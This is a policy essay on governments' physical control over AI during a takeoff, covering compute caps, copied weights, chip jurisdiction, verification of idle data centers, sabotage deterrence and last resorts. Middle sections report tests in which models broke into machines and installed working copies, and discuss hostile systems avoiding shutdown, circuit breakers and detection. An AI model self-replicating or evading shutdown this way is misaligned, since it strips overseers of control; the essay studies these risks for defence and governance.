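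A cap on compute holdings limits the size of a cluster or a developer's total number of chips, regardless of their use. Inspectors can check compliance by counting chips, and the cap restricts training, experiments and automated researchers together. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Miotti's ban on clusters above 10¹⁹ operations a second would allow roughly 10,000 of them. At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster would need eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. The cluster cap is therefore far stricter than the ban on training in the same proposal.

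In a long halt, a cap is the strongest of these repairs because it also slows the search for better algorithms. But during a takeoff, officials could impose it only by switching off most of a leading developer's chips, so it would depend on the same orders and switches as any other shutdown. Officials would also have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip can ever train a dangerous model.

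Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted a halt to last more than a few months. Inspectors could regularly interview leading researchers, and a secret program would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed because there are so few of them. These restrictions would be intrusive and could not undo published discoveries. They would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

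## How automation and copied models weaken physical control

Thresholds and caps limit the training of new models. A finished model is harder to control, because anyone who has its weights can run it on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. Physical control also weakens as people rely more on AI services, because a shutdown becomes more disruptive. It would weaken further if machines took over building chips and power plants.

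### The hardware that one copy needs

A model's chips have to hold the whole weights file in fast memory to run it at a useful speed, so the size of that file sets the minimum hardware. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the file takes up 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) ran it on one server with eight of its own MI355X chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide from an open-source software project, recommends two servers if the chips are Nvidia's older H200s.

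The leading American companies don't publish the size of their models. Nesov's estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* is about 10 trillion parameters for the largest models of 2026. If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights take up

10 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹² bytes,

or 5 terabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so one rack is enough.

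| Model | Size of weights | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Best small open models, August 2025 | Under 32 gigabytes | One gaming card |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 8 AMD MI355X or 16 Nvidia H200 chips |
| Largest models of 2026, estimated | 5 terabytes | One rack of 72 GB200 chips |

These are minimums, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3 efficiently, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. But one rack can do the work of many people. Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack running a one-trillion-parameter model on fairly long requests can serve about 130 users at once before adding more stops increasing its total output. Those users could be AI agents instead of people.

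Nesov estimates that training one of the largest models takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would occupy about 417,000 H100s for three months. A GB200 rack does roughly as much arithmetic as 180 H100s, so training such a model takes over 2,000 times as much hardware as running one copy on a single rack.

Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of these racks and their GB300 successors by the end of 2025. Nobody publishes a count of the sites that hold them. There would be about 960 sites if the average site had 50 racks, and 4,800 if it had 10. One rack draws about 140 kilowatts, which is less than many supermarkets use and about 1/700 of what a 100-megawatt data center draws. Data centers of that size are easy to find from the air.

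Even a shutdown order that reaches nearly all AI chips is not enough to stop a model that has spread. If the world has 35 million H100 equivalents and governments switch off 99 percent of them, the remaining 350,000 could run about 1,900 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model, or about 20,000 copies of Kimi K3.

### Copies made by people

Copies of a model can spread without the model escaping. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights themselves, and no government can recall the files. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though small models often do better on benchmarks than in practice.

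In a fast takeoff, however, public models would quickly fall behind. A lab progressing at ten times the ordinary pace would extend its lead by four months every 12 days. The dangerous weights would exist only on that lab's machines and any others it had sent them to, until someone leaked, stole or published them. Copying 5 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes a little over an hour. Once outsiders had a copy, shutting down the lab would still stop its research, but the model could keep running elsewhere.

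### Can models copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights, installing them on new machines, getting the money or computing power to keep running, and avoiding being shut down. The institute tested these abilities separately. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each.

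In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which reported the first test that combined breaking into a machine with installing a working copy of a model there. Success rates rose steeply between model generations.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
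| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Both companies have released stronger models since, so current rates are probably higher.

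The closed models in the table had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model called Qwen instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models copied their own weights, and one small enough to run on a single chip succeeded in 33 percent of runs. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from a machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India. Each copy made the next without human help, and all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. At that pace, a single chain could make about 480 copies in the 18 days a government response might take.

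That number assumes an endless supply of easy targets. The researchers told the models to spread, built targets with one simple weakness and no defenses, and gave each one a suitable chip. Real owners of AI chips would often notice a strange program using them, because the chips are expensive and usually busy. An outside security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, but knew of no language model that had done so outside a test.

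*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, rates the evidence on self-copying as speculative. It finds that neither of two conflicting studies from 2025 showed a model copying itself over a long period while getting resources and avoiding detection. The Palisade results fill part of that gap because they combine breaking in with self-copying, but they don't show that a copy could pay for its computing power or survive a determined search. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that breaking into real companies is no longer the main obstacle.

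Developers' own rules may not give a government much warning. As Air and colleagues note, Anthropic's rules once called for stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself, but Anthropic dropped that trigger. OpenAI has moved self-copying to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

### What scattered copies could do

Hidden copies would do AI research much more slowly than a large lab. Nesov expects the largest labs to have 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing hardware by the end of 2026. Three gigawatts would power about 21,000 GB200 racks. Copies that controlled 100 hidden racks would have about 0.5 percent of that compute. If research progress is proportional to compute, work that takes the lab a month would take the copies about 18 years. If progress falls less steeply than compute, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies, it would take them about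 three and a half years.

The copies would also struggle to train a large successor, because machines in different cities exchange data far more slowly than machines in one building. Over time, they might also find fewer poorly guarded chips to use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top labs could hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less for anyone else.

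This is a good reason to shut down a leading lab's clusters even after its weights have leaked. A shutdown helps less if the danger comes from what the model can already do. Hacking, scams and stealing money are easy to divide among separate machines, and a few hundred capable agents could do a great deal of harm without making any progress in AI research.

Copies also make it harder to end a shutdown safely. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a hostile system from eliminating it. If officials restore power and network connections while inactive copies remain on scattered devices, the system can start up again. They would need a way to search the machines they had switched off, and could never be sure they had found every copy.

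### Why dependence makes officials hesitate

The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 caused little disruption. The model had been available for only three days, so few customers had built anything important on it, and they could switch to Anthropic's older models. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

AI use is growing fast enough to make that a near-term problem. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's AI providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a quarter. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion in one month, about 700 million each. The worldwide total has been growing about tenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to serve such requests grows only 3.4-fold a year and expects a shortage. If a government stopped one large provider, the others might have little spare capacity for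 its customers.

Token counts measure how much people use AI, which is only a rough guide to how much they depend on it. Someone who loses the AI summary above a list of search results can still read the results. Software failures give a better idea of the disruption a sudden stop can cause. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but owners had to repair many of the machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. An AI shutdown wouldn't break customers' computers, so recovery might be easier, but the shutdown could last much longer than 78 minutes.

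A simple rule shows how such costs affect the decision to stop. Suppose a shutdown costs C and would prevent harm worth H if the danger is real. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of danger is higher than

C / H.

If a shutdown costs $1 billion and the harm would be $100 billion, officials should act once they think the harm is more than 1 percent likely. In the earlier example of a warning system with frequent false alarms, one alarm meant a 4 percent chance of a takeoff, which would be enough to justify a shutdown. If the shutdown cost $10 billion, the chance would have to be more than 10 percent, so officials would wait for a second signal and miss more takeoffs. If the cost of a shutdown rose as fast as AI use, it would go from $1 billion to $10 billion in only a year.

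People who would lose from a shutdown can also influence whether it happens. *Can't we just unplug it?* compares widely used AI to a bank that is too big to fail, because everyone who relies on it has a reason to oppose switching it off. The paper predicts some resistance from people who are emotionally attached to AI companions or worry about the AI's own welfare.

Governments sometimes act despite high economic costs. In the spring of 2020, many closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow Covid-19. But people could already see hospitals filling up, whereas few people outside a lab would see a takeoff.

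### Planning a shutdown before people depend on AI

A government can prepare for a shutdown so that it does less damage. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing would also make officials more willing to order a shutdown, and gives priority to food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power. Such preparations are politically easier than slowing AI development because they are also useful in other emergencies.

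Companies could also run research and serve customers on separate clusters, so that an order could stop one without the other. In a wider shutdown, customers could switch to a smaller model. Epoch AI's capacity figures imply that a one-trillion-parameter model could handle all of the world's 5 billion tokens a second on only about 3 to 8 percent of the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. Essential services would need a small part of that. Frontier models would need far more because they are much larger.

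The fallback would not suit customers who need the best model, and companies would have to test their systems on the weaker one before an emergency. A developer could also use any exempt cluster to continue its research, so inspectors would have to check that each cluster was serving only the customers on the list. A hospital that kept its own copy of an open model on one server would be less dependent on outside providers, but if thousands of organizations did the same, governments would have thousands more sites to watch.

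Gruetzemacher also wants automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall sharply. He thinks they suit accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, and that governments could install them now with little political difficulty. Against a system that is deliberately resisting control, he prefers a planned series of increasingly severe steps that officials authorize. That distinction makes sense, since a hostile system could learn what triggers an automatic breaker and avoid setting it off.

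### When machines build the chips and power plants

Every physical means of control so far relies on people. Engineers can refuse to restart a cluster, drivers can refuse to deliver diesel, and a chip factory can't run for long without its staff. Automation would reduce the number of people whose refusal would matter, and could also speed up the supply of new chips and electricity.

Besides the software loop, Forethought describes two slower feedback loops in an intelligence explosion. AI can improve chip technology, which takes longer because factories have to put the improvements into production. It can also produce more chips, which requires new factories, power plants and mines.

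In its essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects physical production to speed up in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, which could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace them, and robot factories could build copies of themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought thinks the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

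Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure using government data on what 402 American industries buy from one another. He calculates that if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested its output, physical output could double about every year with 2017 production methods. If the economy reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. Growth from today's economy would be slower because few of the necessary robots exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

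Even this would not immediately speed up chip supply. The world's stock of AI compute already doubles about every nine months, faster than Binder's automated economy would. Automation would matter more by sustaining that growth when shortages of workers, factories and electricity would otherwise slow it.

### How short the doubling time could get

Energy sets one physical limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to repay the energy that went into it. When all the output goes into making more panels, the shortest possible doubling time is

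0.69 × payback time,

or about seven days in this case. One reader of Forethought's essay objected that the energy needed to make solar panels could rule out its fastest doubling times.

Binder examines this limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Today's energy systems take around a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. He designs a stripped-down solar power system whose parts need to last only one year, and finds that it could do this in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines. The doubling time would be about 16 days after including the factories that make the parts and the delays in building them. Other versions give between ten days and a month.

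Some of the technology in this design isn't yet in large-scale production, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. He also acknowledges that chips and robots might grow more slowly than energy, because they depend on longer and more complicated supply chains. The 16 days are therefore a limit for one sector, not a forecast for AI chips.

The next table shows what each doubling time would mean for a shutdown.

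| Doubling time | What a one-month halt in growth withholds | Time for a surviving 10% to grow back |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (AI compute today) | 8% | 2.5 years |
| 1 year (Binder's automated economy) | 6% | 3.3 years |
| 16 days (Binder's energy limit) | About 270% | 53 days |

At the shortest doubling time, halting new production, even for a few weeks, would become one of the most powerful ways for governments to intervene. But if a shutdown missed a tenth of the industry and that tenth could rebuild on its own, the shutdown would fail within two months.

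### Robots, repairs and skilled workers

Robot production is far from supporting this. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, so superintelligent planners or robots that build robots could exceed these estimates.

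In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without any human labor. Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years.

Lee stresses repairs and unwritten knowledge. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is of little use in a remote mine, and thousands of workers in Taiwan keep particular chip-making machines running with knowledge that no textbook records. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by trial and error.

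Physical control depends more on how many people are still needed than on when that number reaches zero. Cotra suggests that an AI civilization might need only thousands of people to do leftover physical tasks under its direction. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because someone has to be present at each mine and telephone pole. A strike or a government order could stop an industry that relies on tens of millions of people, but a few thousand would be easier to pay, threaten or replace.

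Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This weakens the argument that leftover human tasks would slow growth, but a government could still use those tasks for control. If an automated power plant needs a technician once a month, the state can stop the plant by keeping the technician away, although that might take a month.

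Automation could help a government that planned for it. An automated factory has no workforce to persuade, so one valid command could stop it, as long as its owner or the state still controlled the machines. Gruetzemacher recommends that energy infrastructure have physical shutdown switches that only people can operate, and that autonomous machines have cryptographic authorization built into their hardware. New factories and power plants take months or years to build, so a government would have time to require these controls before they opened.

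## Compute beyond one state's reach

A government can require switches and authorization only at sites where it can enforce its orders. The share of the world's AI compute at those sites depends on where the chips are, who owns them, who runs the data center and who rents the machines.

### Where the chips are

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's known AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5 percent.

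Ownership is more lopsided. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies combined at just over 5 percent.

China's share of the world's compute is larger under broader definitions. Smuggled chips add about 3 percent of the world's stock, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and puts China's share at about an eighth.

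The companies that could start a takeoff use a minority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. That is about 30 percent of the roughly 20 million in existence. An order that named only these five would stop most frontier research in the United States, but it would leave a lot of hardware available to anyone who had the companies' model weights.

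### What one order could reach

American companies also run many data centers in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. Projects operated by American companies accounted for 18 percent of the total number but 48 percent of the investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of investment value was 56 percent.

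These figures allow a rough estimate of an American order's reach. About 10 percent of the world's AI compute is in neither the United States nor China. If American companies run 56 percent of that and nothing in China, an order to them would reach

75 + 0.56 × 10 ≈ 81 percent.

| Who gives the order | Compute on its own territory | Adding its companies' sites abroad | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|
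| United States | 75% | About 81% | About 19% |
| China | 15% | About 15% | About 85% |
| Both together | 90% | About 96% | About 4% |

The figures in the second column are less certain than they look, because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2024, found little information about projects in China, and could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI investment. Even the 4 percent in the last row amounted to about 800,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That is more than SpaceXAI was using, though it was spread among many owners.

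International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. Richardson and colleagues stress that this claim differs from control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and the host country. The American and Chinese laws they cite compel companies to hand over data held abroad, but an order to shut down a data center abroad would go further. The host government could send police to keep the machines running, and most of the technicians would live there.

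Renting chips across borders further complicates intervention because each government has influence over a different company. China's Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips owned by a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The United States could pressure Nvidia, Japan could order the provider to cut Tencent off, and China could tell Tencent to stop its work. Only the Japanese order would switch anything off. If Tencent stopped, the provider could rent the chips to someone else.

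A joint order will probably reach a smaller share of the world's compute in the future. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11 percent of the world's compute by the end of the decade.

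Some companies also want to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and they wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Google has announced two prototype satellites for early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. At one GB200 rack per satellite, a gigawatt of computing would take about 7,000 satellites, so orbital compute won't matter in a takeoff that happens soon.

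Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, so an American order would still bind an American operator. But a satellite has no utility, landlord or fuel supplier, and no inspector can visit it. If the operator refused to switch it off, a government could try to block its radio links, but the chips could keep computing on solar power.

### The cost of halting alone

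An American halt would leave China with its own compute, which at the end of 2025 was about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, including smuggled chips. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. A president who could stop every American lab within days might therefore decide not to, for fear of giving China the lead.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a deal between the two countries that bound nobody else would last perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates assume ordinary progress. If the leader is ahead by L days of ordinary progress, and the rival moves at s times the ordinary pace, the rival catches up after

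L / s days.

| Lead when the halt begins | Rival at the ordinary pace | Rival at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60 days | 6 days |
| 6 months | 180 days | 18 days |
| 15 months | 450 days | 45 days |

A lab can quickly gain the lead shown in the last row. If it starts six months ahead and runs at ten times the ordinary pace for 30 days, while its rival does not speed up, its lead grows by nine months, to fifteen. A government that mainly fears its rival therefore has a reason to halt late, after its own lab has become more capable and probably more dangerous.

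The rival might also be slower than the table assumes. Followers learn from the leader's products and publications, and a halt would stop new ones. Chinese chips are also divided among many companies, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would take about five times as long to get through an intelligence explosion. But a rival that stole the leader's weights and code would catch up immediately.

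An invented example shows how the choice depends on what the other side does. Suppose that carrying on has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of a rival gaining a decisive lead. Halting alone cuts the first chance only to 6 percent, because the rival continues, and raises the second to 30 percent. Officials should then halt only if they consider catastrophe more than

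(30 − 5) / (10 − 6) ≈ 6

times as bad as losing the race. Someone who expects catastrophe to mean human extinction would easily accept that. But an official who thinks the danger is a tenth as large, so that halting alone lowers it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, would need a ratio of more than 60. If both countries halted, the chance of a rival's lead would not rise, and even the skeptical official might agree.

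*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that if the United States has a large lead, it could halt first and use the lead time to negotiate with China. China might take the warning more seriously because halting would be a sacrifice for the United States. If the lead is small, the two countries would probably have to halt together. Officials would therefore need to know how large the lead is, and the paper lists measuring it among the most important open research questions.

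### MIRI's off switch

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build an off switch for AI, consisting of laws, institutions and technical systems, before they agree that they need one. Officials would use it first to contain the immediate emergency, then to hold a pause of months to years, and then to maintain a moratorium until researchers knew how to proceed safely.

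Barnett and colleagues say authorities may need to be able to restrict training, inference, and post-training, the further work that makes a trained model more capable. Which of these restrictions matter depends on whether a dangerous model already exists.

They graded 35 technical measures by readiness. Fifteen got the top grade, meaning no technological hurdle stands in the way. Twelve need significant effort, and eight lack even working prototypes. Some examples:

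| Purpose | Ready | Needs significant effort | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shipment records, site inspections | Moving chips into a few registered data centers | Tracking built into the hardware |
| Limiting production | Closing factories in a way rivals can check | Restricting equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain required controls |
| Controlling use | Restrictions at the data center | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls in chips, monitoring of home computers |
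| Containing models | Limits on open release | Securing weights and algorithms | Models that run only on approved hardware |

The grade for location tracking is probably too low now that Nvidia has a tool for it. A top grade also doesn't mean a measure is politically feasible. For example, closing every advanced chip factory needs no new technology, but Taiwan would have to agree to it or be forced.

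Before a crisis, someone must already know where the chips are, which laws apply and who gives the order, and inspectors must already be trained. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of chips to begin soon because it gets harder as more chips spread. Scher and colleagues argue that registering only new chips would not be enough, even if they soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

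One draft agreement would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition and move any clusters larger than 16 H100 equivalents into monitored buildings. Intelligence agencies and police would look for any that were not moved. If a country refused, the coalition would start with sanctions and could go on to disrupt its AI projects.

The agreement would leave the chips intact so that people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that this shortens the warning time if a country breaks out. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

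10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁶) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. If the coalition had instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose the riskier version because they thought governments were likelier to accept it.

### Checking that a data center is idle

Two rivals that agree to halt will each want proof that the other's machines are off. The times in this table are rough estimates.

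| Check | Time for one result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | Hours to days | A small part of a site still running |
| Electricity meters | Seconds to minutes | Power generated on site |
| Visit by inspectors | One to five days after the request | A restart after they leave |
| Cameras and resident inspectors | Continuous | Sites that nobody declared |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | Unpredictable | Small, loyal teams |

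Satellites can observe data centers without the host state's permission, and they are already used this way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Chinese data center partly by watching its cooling tower fans, which leave colored smears in satellite images when they turn. In March 2026 one new building had cooling towers but no visible vapor, so Epoch AI judged that the building was not yet fully running. In the next image it describes, from May 12, the fans were moving. A government could take images far more often than every two months, but clouds can hide a site for days.

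Proving that a site is completely idle is harder than seeing that it is busy. If 5 megawatts of AI servers kept running at a 100-megawatt site, it would look almost idle from above. Those 5 megawatts would power about 36 GB200 racks, each able to run a copy of one of 2026's largest models. Meters would show the load if inspectors had installed them on every source of power, including the generators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that power readings may also help show whether a site is developing AI or serving customers, which would matter in a halt that let some services continue.

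Inspectors can settle the question by visiting the site, if they get in quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives, and then up to 108 hours before the team must have access to the site. Together these can take five days, which is longer than the three-day training run. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. For AI, inspectors would probably have to live near the largest sites. They could also disconnect the racks and seal the power connectors, so that a restart would take visible work instead of one command.

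These checks don't cover undeclared sites. Epoch AI's public database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). Intelligence agencies presumably know of more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes searching for unexplained electricity use, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It also warns that a military reactor could supply a hidden site of that size, and that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts after three years.

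According to the paper, human sources should be usable within a year, sooner than many technical methods. They are poorly suited to a deadline, because an agency can't control when a whistleblower comes forward. Still, a secret project would need builders, chip suppliers and some of the few thousand people who can do frontier research, any of whom might reveal it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that can't get its rival to agree to a halt might try to impose one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threatened sabotage would start with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks and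 finally to physical attacks on data centers. To keep a conflict limited, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states spell out these steps in advance and build data centers far from cities.

The proposal addresses the incentive problem because a government that doesn't trust its rival to halt can still expect the rival to fear an attack. It also needs no treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like it already exists between the great powers.

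*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* objects that this deterrent works only if each side can see the other's progress and stop it before it produces a decisive advantage. Security at AI labs would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for a foreign government to get in, so a lab that secured its weights properly would undermine the deterrent. The paper rates the risk of war as high.

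Timing is a second difficulty. A lab's research can speed up tenfold without any outward sign, so a rival must decide whether to attack on ambiguous intelligence, unlike a government responding to an unmistakable nuclear attack. Covert sabotage that spoils a training run may gain only days, because the lab can return to an earlier checkpoint. Destroying the chips would delay the lab much longer, since a new American data center typically takes two years to build, but it would also be an act of war against a country that may have nuclear weapons. Forethought's doubts about whether a government would strike also apply here.

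Data centers have already become military targets. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data center during the recent war between Iran and the United States, and Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that even a prolonged war that delayed construction by a year and brought high insurance costs would leave the returns on a data center there only 7.8 percent below those in the United States. Occasional attacks may therefore do little to discourage building, though a sustained campaign against one developer could do more.

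### Last resorts

If an AI system had already spread around the world, a government could not stop it by attacking a few data centers. Vermeer's RAND paper considers using an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown or specialized AI against such a system. He found the first two risky and probably insufficient.

The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, and disabled several satellites. The effect on modern computers is uncertain, and shielded machines might survive. The electricity grid would probably suffer more than a data center with its own generators, so hospitals and water systems could fail while the AI kept running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of an attack.

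Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but many governments would have to act together to do it. Egypt could disconnect itself because four companies carried most of its traffic, whereas the global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and is designed to route around failures. Even after a shutdown, copies of the AI would keep running on the disconnected machines, and the people trying to find those copies would lose their own communications. Payments, deliveries and medical services would start to break down within hours.

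Specialized AI could in principle find and remove the hostile system's copies, or occupy the computers they needed. This would leave the grid and the network running, and it is the only one of the three options that could follow the hostile system from machine to machine. But developers would have to build and test the specialized AI beforehand. It would also have to spread through other people's computers without permission and keep up with a system that was adapting to it, so it could become hard to control.
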